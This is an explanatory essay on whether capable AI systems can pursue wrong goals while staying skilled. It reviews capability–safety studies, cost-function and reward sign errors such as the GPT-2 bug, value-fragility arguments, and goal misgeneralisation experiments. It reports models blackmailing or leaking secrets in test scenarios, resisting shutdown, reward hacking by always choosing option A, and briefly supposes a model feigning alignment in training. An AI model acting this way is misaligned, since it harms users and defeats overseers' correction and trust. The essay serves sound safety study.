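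Two later studies found that more capable models were little or no safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models take dangerous options in areas such as cybersecurity, and its safety scores were almost unrelated to general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour as agents. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks, but in fictional scenarios they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets. The link between knowledge and these harmful acts mostly faded when the researchers added newer models, so it would be rash to conclude that more knowledgeable models blackmail more. A more telling result is that models with similar knowledge scores had different safety scores depending on which company made them.

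Other evidence suggests the opposite, that behaviour improves with capability. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios where behaving well has some downside, and scored 37 behaviours. More capable models behaved distinctly better. *LPS-Bench* (2026) likewise found that more capable computer-use agents acted more safely over long tasks, although capability alone did not make them reliably safe.

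| What the test measures | Source | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | Ren and colleagues | 0.82 |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | Ren and colleagues | 0.81 |
| 37 behaviours under pressure | Petrova and Burden | 0.72 |
| Avoiding dangerous options | *PropensityBench* | 0.10 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Wang and colleagues | −0.44 (−0.16 with newer models) |
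| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in games | Ren and colleagues | about −0.5 |
| Honesty under pressure | *The MASK Benchmark* | −0.60 (with training compute) |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Ren and colleagues | −0.67 |

Some of the disagreement probably arises because some tests of conduct also measure ability. Resisting a manipulative user over several turns, for example, takes skill as well as good intentions. Companies that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford more safety training, so ability and good conduct would be correlated even if ability didn't improve conduct.

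If capability and conduct again follow bell curves, a model in the top tenth for capability has about a 4 per cent chance of below-average conduct when the correlation is 0.72, about 43 per cent when it is 0.10, and about 80 per cent when it is −0.44. So even under the most favourable study, a very capable model could behave badly, and under the less favourable ones this is much more likely. But below-average conduct is far from catastrophic, and none of these studies measures how often a model has one disastrous flaw.

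### Is good conduct one thing?

A selective failure also requires the flaw to stay fairly separate from other kinds of conduct. If all good conduct came from one source, a model willing to betray its users would probably also lie, flatter and manipulate, and people would have many chances to notice. Petrova and Burden found something like this, with a single component accounting for 60.2 per cent of the variation in their 37 behaviours. The exception was self-preservation, which had almost no relation to the rest and, if anything, a slightly negative one. This exception matters because a system that resists being switched off is one of the standard worries about advanced AI.

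Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and reached a different conclusion. One factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation, so they needed three factors: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Strict models also refused more harmless requests, so a higher score on one safety test often meant a lower score on another.

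OpenAI's own models show an even looser pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, and the first component accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation, compared with the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. Models from one company probably differ less than models from nine, which would weaken any correlation. When the same researchers trained a model to behave well in conversations about health, it also improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Different kinds of good conduct therefore seem to share something, at least when training targets it directly.

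None of these studies can reveal a weakness that every model shares, because a correlation only describes differences between models. Test items on which all models get the same score carry no information about those differences, so Petrova and Burden dropped 27 of them, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped them too. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models can apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives, suggests that shared weaknesses exist. The best of its 15 models scored 4.41 for comprehension, but none scored above 3.08 for avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was by far the most capable model but barely safer than Kimi-K2.6.

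### Patient EVR and single-subject delusions

Older evidence from people shows that conduct can deteriorate while intelligence stays intact. In *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition after Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (1985), Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, a successful accountant with a family. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the front of his brain, along with tissue from the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business venture that others had warned him against, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. When Damasio and Jeffrey Saver later gave him social problems and moral dilemmas on paper, he answered them well. He still knew how to act but failed to apply that knowledge in his own life, which is roughly the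 split that Ren and colleagues suspected in language models.

Delusions can be even narrower. A person with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. Some patients reason normally about nearly everything else and can see why others find the story hard to believe, yet they keep believing it despite evidence that would convince anyone else. These patients do something close to what Loosemore found incredible for an intelligent system, which is to recognise an objection to its conclusion and carry on regardless.

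These cases show that high measured intelligence does not guarantee sound conduct or sound beliefs on every subject. They are weaker evidence that a selective failure can be dangerous. EVR still scored well on intelligence tests, but he could no longer run his own life, let alone pursue a harmful plan with skill. Many people with Capgras delusion never search for the spouse they believe has been replaced, as if the belief barely affected their other plans, though a few do attack the supposed impostor. An able swindler is a more ordinary and perhaps better example, because the swindler uses skill to do harm.

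Brains are also weak evidence about trained networks. EVR's condition followed the loss of particular brain tissue, and different brain regions do partly different work. He had also behaved well for decades before the operation. A language model gets its skills and its conduct from the same training, which adjusts the same set of numbers for both, and it may never have acquired good conduct. Neurologists also write up patients because they are unusual, so these cases are poor evidence of how often abilities and conduct separate, even in people.

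## One wrong term in an otherwise sound objective

A machine can most easily be skilled yet behave badly when separate parts determine its skill and its conduct, as in a planner where one part predicts the results of each action and another scores them. If an engineer gets the scoring wrong, the predictions remain just as accurate, and the planner carries out a terrible choice as competently as a good one.

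### The car's cost function

A few numbers show how the casualty-seeking car could come about. Suppose a self-driving car gives each manoeuvre a cost and picks the lowest:

cost = 10 × passenger harm + 10 × harm to others + delay

Someone has stepped into the road ahead, and a crowd is standing to one side. The car can brake, which jolts its passengers slightly and loses time. It can also drive on and hit the person in the road, or steer at the crowd, which takes a small detour and hurts five people. The last three columns of the table give the cost of each manoeuvre under a sound formula, one without the second term, and one with a minus sign on that term.

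| Manoeuvre | Passenger harm | Harm to others | Delay | Sound | Term missing | Term reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drive on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Steer at the crowd | 0 | 5 | 1 | 51 | 1 | −49 |

The car with the sound objective brakes, the car with the missing term drives on, and the car with the reversed term steers toward the crowd. All three make the same nine correct predictions.

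Omitting the term for harm to people makes the car indifferent to them, while reversing it makes the car act as if it were malicious. The indifferent car hits the person in the road because stopping would take time, and it avoids the crowd only because reaching it would require a detour. If roadworks added 2 units of delay to the road ahead, the car would steer through the crowd, because that would delay it by only 1. An indifferent machine can therefore do as much damage as a malicious one when people are in its way, although only the malicious one would seek them out.

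An error in the size of the weight matters less. If the weight on harm to others is w, the penalty is 3 for braking, w for driving on and 5w + 1 for steering at the crowd. The car brakes whenever w is above 3, so an engineer who typed 4 instead of 10 would still get the right decision here. The mistake would matter in closer cases. If the person had an even chance of jumping clear, the penalty for driving on would be 5 with the right weight and 2 with the wrong one, so the car with the wrong weight wouldn't brake.

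The builders have achieved all of Kruel's N successes here because they were trying to build a safe car. The dangerous car differs from the safe one by a single character. That doesn't make the slip likely, and engineers would presumably notice on the first day at the test track if the car steered at crowds. They might take longer to notice the missing term, because a car without it drives just like the safe one on an empty road.

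### A sign error at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI once reversed an objective by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how they trained GPT-2, then the company's language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Paid labellers read four continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a text, and then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly.

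A high score doesn't guarantee readable text, so the researchers subtracted a penalty. The full reward for a continuation y of a passage x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the continuation under the new model, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is large when the new model is likely to produce text that the original would rarely produce. Since the original produced fairly fluent English, the penalty keeps the new model fluent too.

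While reorganising their code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They had told the labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its tone was cheerful. The flipped reward therefore favoured explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when it was continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They found it remarkable that the bug had produced "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish.

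The text stayed fluent because the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues note that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. That makes sense if the first flip negated all of R, which would have turned the penalty into a bonus for straying from ordinary English. The second flip turned that bonus back into a penalty.

In an invented example, a cheerful sentence has a score of 2 and a penalty of 1, an obscene sentence has a score of −2 and a penalty of 1, and a line of gibberish has a score of 0 and a penalty of 30. The intended rewards, score minus penalty, are 1, −3 and −30, so training favours the cheerful sentence. If the bug had only negated the whole formula, the rewards would have been −1, 3 and 30, and the model would have learned to write gibberish. But the bug also flipped the penalty's sign, so the rewards are −3, 1 and −30, and training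 favours the obscene sentence.

The same is true of the car. If a bug reversed its entire cost function, the car would also favour delay and harm to its own passengers, and it might do best by parking in the road, like the stalled cars, and letting the delay build up. A reversal is most dangerous when it leaves intact the parts of the objective that keep the system working.

This gives Kruel some support, because flipping the reward usually produced nonsense. But one bug caused both flips in GPT-2's training, so multiplying two small probabilities as if the flips were independent would badly underestimate the chance of getting them together. The case also suggests that learning human preferences well doesn't protect against a reversal. The reward model had learned what people found offensive, and the reversed training rewarded GPT-2 for producing it.

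The harm was small because GPT-2 could write only a couple of dozen words at a time and the fault was obvious to anyone who read them. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that had gone wrong, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers stop a production line.

A milder omission in the same project was harder to spot. In a separate task, the researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They had told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but not to penalise copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, 98 per cent of the time for news articles and 71 per cent for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by wide margins. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, and admitted that they had failed to catch this during training. They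 also checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy, and judged 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones accurate.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Omissions are probably more common than reversals, since nobody can write down everything people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission is disastrous. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and human utility U rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so a cost function C, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. A robot receives a *proxy*, a stand-in for what its designers want, that depends on only some of the attributes. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it without limit.

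If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute a little and spending the freed resources on one the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

The lowest possible value might be tolerable, though, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. For each level of utility u, there is a set of feasible states that are at least that good. This set is compact, roughly, if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the set is compact for every u, optimising any proxy that leaves something out eventually brings utility down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some u, this guarantee fails for at least one such proxy.

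Diminishing returns are enough to meet the compactness condition, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute rises. They also require that each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and that the resources needed to raise an attribute further never fall close to zero.

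A world with two attributes is enough to see the effect. Suppose

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y), with x + y ≤ 0,

so that once resources are fully used, each extra unit of x costs a unit of y. The world starts at x = −1 and y = 1, where utility is about −3.1. A robot that cares only about x begins to raise it. When both attributes reach 0, utility is −2, the best this world allows. But the robot keeps going. At x = 1 utility is back to −3.1, at x = 5 it is about −148, and it has no floor unless y has one.

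Until halfway through that first stretch, the robot did exactly what its owners would have wanted, and anyone who had watched only that part would have called it a success.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the more familiar example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at about 6.4, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total falls to 14.1. This loss is serious but not catastrophic,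 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not increase revenue or engagement.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats the gap between a designer's goals and a system's behaviour as what economists call a principal–agent problem, and cites this theorem as its formal statement. The result is general in that it holds however the robot optimises. But it assumes that the robot pursues the proxy without limit and can reshape the world as far as the proxy requires, that the omitted attributes have no lower limit that would be tolerable, and that nobody steps in. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a highly capable system with an incomplete objective would be dangerous, but it can't show that anyone will build one.

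Relaxing the assumptions can remove the danger. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, and its proxy values the other attributes as people do, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A car under this rule would brake even if its objective had no term for harm to others, because driving on and steering at the crowd would both change the condition of bystanders. The rule is hard to give a robot because it covers a long list of things that nobody has written down.

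In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can also make an incomplete objective less dangerous by revising it as the robot works. Suppose the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only to benefit the ones in its proxy. People can then keep giving it whichever attributes matter most at the moment, and each step will improve things as long as the robot moves slowly enough for them to react and lets them change its objective. If the robot might instead wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once, which achieves nothing.

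### Yudkowsky's mind without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless something with detailed human values shapes it, and that losing a single component of those values could ruin it. His best-known example is a mind that has nearly all of human morality but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, and so replays one superb experience until the end of time.

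If a planner scores a future by adding up its scores for each moment, and gives no credit for variety, then the best future by that score fills every moment with the single highest-scoring experience. The planner is right about which experience is best, but it has no reason to stop repeating it.

Yudkowsky also describes a mind that values the feelings people enjoy but not the events those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another mind values everything except conscious experience and makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

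Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not rediscover human boredom just because trying new things is useful, since usefulness justifies only a limited amount of exploration. Once more searching is unlikely to turn up anything better, a mind that maximises its score will stick with the best option it has found. People still get bored after that point, which he regards as a quirk of how they evolved. Learning what people wanted would not make the mind correct itself either, because, as Bensinger later argued, understanding a goal does not mean caring about it.

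*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes a failure that can't be due to bad prediction. An imaginary device called the Outcome Pump resets time until it gets an outcome that scores well. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants his mother out of a burning building, so he sets the score to rise with her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The device also has an emergency button that lowers the score enormously if he presses it, but a burning beam crushes him before he can.

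The button fails because it is part of the score, so the search favours futures in which nobody presses it. Revising an objective along the way could fail in a similar way, because it works only if the system leaves people able to make revisions.

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the essay is about what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could understand. But the essay tells a story about a device with unlimited powers of search and a goal that someone typed in during a fire. His fragility essay has a similar limit. It leaves most of the argument to his earlier posts, and its examples show what could happen if an AI lacked one value, not that a real AI is likely to lack one.

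### Grace's replies

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenges the fragility argument. She first argues that "human values" covers a region rather than a single point. People would probably disagree with one another even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that region, a future under its control needn't be worse than one under the control of some other human. Incentives may also be enough to make an AI behave well if its values fall within a wider region, since even quite wicked people mostly behave when it suits them, though Grace expects this region to be smaller for more capable systems. One therefore has to show that an AI's values will be too far from human values, not merely imperfect, and nobody knows how far that is.

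The two-attribute world supports her. If the robot's objective gives y half the weight it should have, the robot stops where utility is about −2.12, compared with the best possible −2. Even at one-hundredth of the correct weight, utility ends at about −10.1, which is bad but finite. In this world, the loss becomes unlimited only when the weight is zero.

More generally, suppose a system's score for every possible state is within ε of the true score. The state it picks can then be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its score can be at most ε too high for the state it picks and at most ε too low for the best one. Small scoring errors therefore do little harm if they are small for every state.

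That condition is hard to meet. Developers can compare a system's judgements with their own in ordinary situations, but a powerful planner may search among situations that neither it nor they have met, and it will tend to pick the ones it overrates most. Whether a difference is small also depends on how one measures it. The minus sign in the car's cost function barely changes the code but enormously changes the score for steering at a crowd. Grace's reply is convincing about slightly wrong weights, but it doesn't make a missing or reversed term any less dangerous.

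Grace replies to the boredom example that AI systems don't make that kind of mistake. Systems that learn faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, even though human faces could be called "fragile" because a face without a nose no longer looks normal. She illustrates this with eight unselected generated faces, though she admits she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. She suspects that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down this way, and that people kept the conclusion after AI had changed. If an AI learned her values as well as existing systems learn faces, she thinks it might act on them better than she does.

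This seems right about forgetting. A system that learns from millions of examples of what people like is unlikely to miss something as common as boredom. Grace says she can't describe a value system close enough to human values to survive a lot of training but would still be a disaster. She allows for one serious exception, a system that understands it is in training and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could be almost anything.

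The comparison with faces is weaker for a system that searches for the highest score. A face generator learns to produce typical faces, but a planner looks for whatever its objective rates best, which may be nothing like the examples it learned from. Ziegler and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its score as the reward for GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote readable text when it was penalised for straying from ordinary text, but without that penalty it wrote lines such as "easily easily easily!" The classifier had learned to recognise positive reviews, but the text it scored highest wasn't necessarily a good review, or even a sentence. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for systems that stay close to human examples, and weakens as developers reward systems for finding solutions that no human has shown them.

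A missing nose is also easy to see, whereas the copied summaries show that a learned system can miss something its developers wanted and still please the people judging it. The reversed GPT-2 would pass the face test, since it wrote fluent English and had dropped no feature of what people like and dislike. The fault was in the code that used what it had learned.

Grace also doubts that useful systems will pursue anything as relentlessly as these arguments assume. Perfect maximisation would take more computation than any real machine has, and customers may prefer a system that behaves like a good business manager to one that would do anything to raise profits. A system whose main goal is to win its current chess game has no reason to gather resources during the game. If she is right, a missing term may do only limited damage before the system stops optimising. But developers would have to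 keep choosing such systems even when a more single-minded one got better results.

Yudkowsky's own argument has since moved away from forgotten terms. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long debated him, summarises the newer version in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. It holds that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what that mind will want in a different setting. For example, someone studying early humans would not easily have predicted ice cream or sex with contraception. The failure doesn't require an omission from the objective, because the system picks up its own goals in training, and these may match the intended ones only while its circumstances stay the same.

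## Trained agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong goal

A trained system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward contains no mistake. Developers may reward exactly what they want in every training situation, but another goal may earn the same reward in all of them. The difference between the two goals appears only when the system faces situations unlike those in training.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

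Suppose a household robot gets a reward for each cup it puts in the sink, and every cup in training is white. The goals "put cups in the sink" and "put white things in the sink" then earn the same reward and require the same skills. A robot that learned the second goal would do its job perfectly until it encountered a blue cup, which it would leave where it was, or a white telephone, which it would put in the sink.

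*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and includes a general lemma that training under it may lead to goal misgeneralisation. The lemma doesn't cover which goal the agent will learn. Since the reward doesn't determine the goal, it depends on the learner's tendencies, such as which features it picks up most easily.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out how a slight tendency can grow. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, or rules for choosing actions, and let training change only the weight wᵢ on each. The weights are proportional to e^(ηᵢ), where ηᵢ is an adjustable score. If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ and the whole mixture earns R, then training changes the score at the rate

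dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R).

Training gradually removes any policy that earns less than the best one. But if two policies tie for best, the one the model follows more often at the start gains faster, because each policy's gain is multiplied by how often the model follows it. In an invented example, a model starts by blundering 50 per cent of the time, pursuing the wrong goal 30 per cent of the time and the right goal 20 per cent. Both goals earn full reward and blunders earn nothing. By the time blunders have fallen to about 1 per cent, the model pursues the wrong goal about 80 per cent of the time and the right one less than 19 per cent. This is only a sketch, since real networks don't consist of fixed policies, but it shows how training can remove incompetence and strengthen a wrong goal at the same time.

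### CoinRun

The first clear demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

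For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Changing the contrast of the picture the agent sees instead caused an ordinary failure of skill.

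The agent still picks up many coins because they are often on its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

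To test whether the agent was looking for the end wall or just heading right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there. The training method uses a "critic", a network that estimates how much reward to expect, to guide the network that picks the moves. But the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the agent contained two wrong goals, heading right in the network that picks the moves and reaching the wall in the critic.

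The result depended heavily on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of them, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and randomising its position in more levels helped further. The flaw was harder to remove in a maze, where they trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

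*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, describes another case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. An expert that knew the order moved around with it, and following the expert earned as much reward as working out the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent navigated as well as before but followed the anti-expert, collected repeated penalties and did worse than an agent moving at random would have. The researchers had not set out to produce this behaviour, although they designed many of their other examples to show the effect.

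### Why training corrects skill more reliably than goals

These experiments support what one might call the feedback argument, which is that an agent loses reward in almost every level if it mistimes its jumps, but loses reward for heading right instead of towards the coin only in levels where heading right doesn't lead to the coin. Langosco and colleagues make varied training one of the conditions for goal misgeneralisation, because without it an agent tends to memorise moves and never becomes robustly skilled. But their 100,000 levels varied the obstacles and not the coin's position, so the variety improved the agent's skill without correcting its goal.

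If the crude program is a fair guide, an agent that always runs right would still hit the coin in roughly 55 per cent of the levels with a moved coin. When the coin was moved in 2 per cent of levels, such an agent would therefore lose reward in 45 per cent of those, or about 0.9 per cent of all levels. This small loss was enough to change the goal substantially. Apparently, weak feedback on goals can work quite well if training goes on for long enough, and the serious trouble comes when there is no feedback on goals at all.

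Developers may need only a few examples of the right kind to prevent this failure, but they have to know which kind. The researchers could fix CoinRun easily because they had created the ambiguity and knew that the coin's position had to vary during training. Someone who had never thought about the coin's position would see a competent agent earning a high reward.

A related remedy is to ask a person which goal was intended. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, had a second agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward. Their algorithm produced two guesses about what the original reward was for, and a person could pick the right one by looking at a picture of each. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. The method needed very little human help, but it depended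 on the algorithm producing the right guess.

### Do human feedback and pre-training settle the goal?

The CoinRun agent learned only from the game. A language model learns first from human writing, in pre-training, and then from people's judgements of its answers. Its goals therefore get feedback as well as its skills, and that feedback covers many more situations than where a coin is placed.

A reader commenting on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post announcing the work by Shah and colleagues, suggested that language models might be an exception because their abilities and purposes are so closely tied. One of the researchers agreed about the systems of the time but not about more general and competent ones. The paper included examples from language models, but many of the team's other ideas didn't work well enough to include. One was that a model used to summarising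 news might learn to value stating real-world facts and would then invent some when summarising essays that contained none. The model sometimes made up facts, but mostly it behaved strangely rather than competently pursuing a mistaken goal.

It is unclear how firmly early training fixes a goal. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model's conduct by adding documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, after the main pre-training and before the final stages. Documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once OpenAI trained the model to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, documents about good and bad conduct led to little difference. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to instil a goal by adding text, though a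 batch of documents about AI is a much smaller influence than all human writing.

Early goals lasted longer in an experiment with simpler agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second object. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of which the agents had never seen in training. The agents chose fairly consistently. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would prefer in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. After training on the second object, the agents still valued features of the first, even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second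 object's new features.

Brown and Young also found that shape usually guided an agent's choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. A learner's own tendencies matter, but they are hard to guess in advance. Brown and Young developed a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, but so far only for mazes.

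Pre-training may give an agent the wrong goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent on small grids, where it reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The key systematically influenced which path the agent took. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

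### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Recent robot experiments closely resemble CoinRun. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. Developers usually build one from a model that has already learned from many images and texts, so it starts with much more knowledge than the CoinRun agent had. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined six of these models, which succeed in 85 to 98 per cent of the simulated tasks they trained on.

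The researchers swapped the positions of the object named in the instruction and another object in the scene, then recorded what the gripper closed on first. In one set of tasks, five of the six models went for the right object in less than 1 per cent of attempts, and the sixth, π0.5, did so in 22 per cent. In the remaining attempts, the arms mostly went to where the object had been in training and closed on whatever was there now. The models did much better in some other sets of tasks, and their success depended a good deal on how far the object had moved. In one test, π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 centimetres, but only 24 per cent of those that had moved more than 30.

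Changing the instruction instead of the scene has a similar effect. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robot that had learned to put a named fruit on a plate still went for that fruit in all ten trials when the instruction named a different one. Its movements stayed competent and directed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes a model that kept picking up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter. The four policies tested in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) also mostly kept pursuing the original target.

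The robot model π0.5 can often locate a moved object, but its memory of the usual place overrides the camera images, so its failure is not simply a missing skill. Zhang and colleagues tested this by separately cutting two routes inside the model. One carries the object's name through the part of the network that handles the camera images, which can locate the object. The other carries the instruction directly to the part that produces movements. In 200 trials with moved objects, the intact model reached the right object 29 times. It never did so with the first route cut, and did so 64 times with the second cut. When the objects were in their usual places, cutting the second route led to only one fewer successful reach in 200. As the researchers note, looking for the object and recalling its usual place lead to the same movement in training, so succeeding there does little to make the model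 separate the two.

They then strengthened the first route and weakened the second, without any retraining. Reaches in the hardest set of tasks rose from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent and completed tasks from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Shah and colleagues treat a skill as already present if a modest adjustment reveals it, and by that test π0.5 had much of the necessary skill. But the same adjustment didn't help it find the barbecue sauce, which it seems unable to pick out by name. An older model in the same family, π0, never reached a moved object, whichever route was cut. Some of these similar-looking failures therefore came from wrong goals and others from missing skills, and the researchers could tell them apart only by looking inside the models.

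### Language models that learn to choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A, and rewarded ten small models only for correct answers. A model could therefore earn the reward by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

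Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, not far above chance, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26 to 94 per cent. Some models still calculated the right answer but then chose the wrong option. One correctly found a 2-dollar difference between the prices of two juice boxes, which was option D, but chose A. By the stricter of two measures, Qwen2.5-1.5B made this error on about 29 per cent of problems. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept answering correctly, but size can't be the whole explanation because Llama 3.1-8B is larger than several models that were less affected.

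The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects and was hard to remove. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A rose from 27 to 77 per cent. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models further with the answers shuffled. Some recovered, but two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84 per cent of the questions from other subjects.

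Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in a sharper split. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. At first the model played each about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65. On identical questions labelled B, it fell from 40 per cent to zero because the model now always answered as Alice. The model hadn't lost the knowledge. Rewarding it on questions labelled B instead had the opposite effect. Much larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

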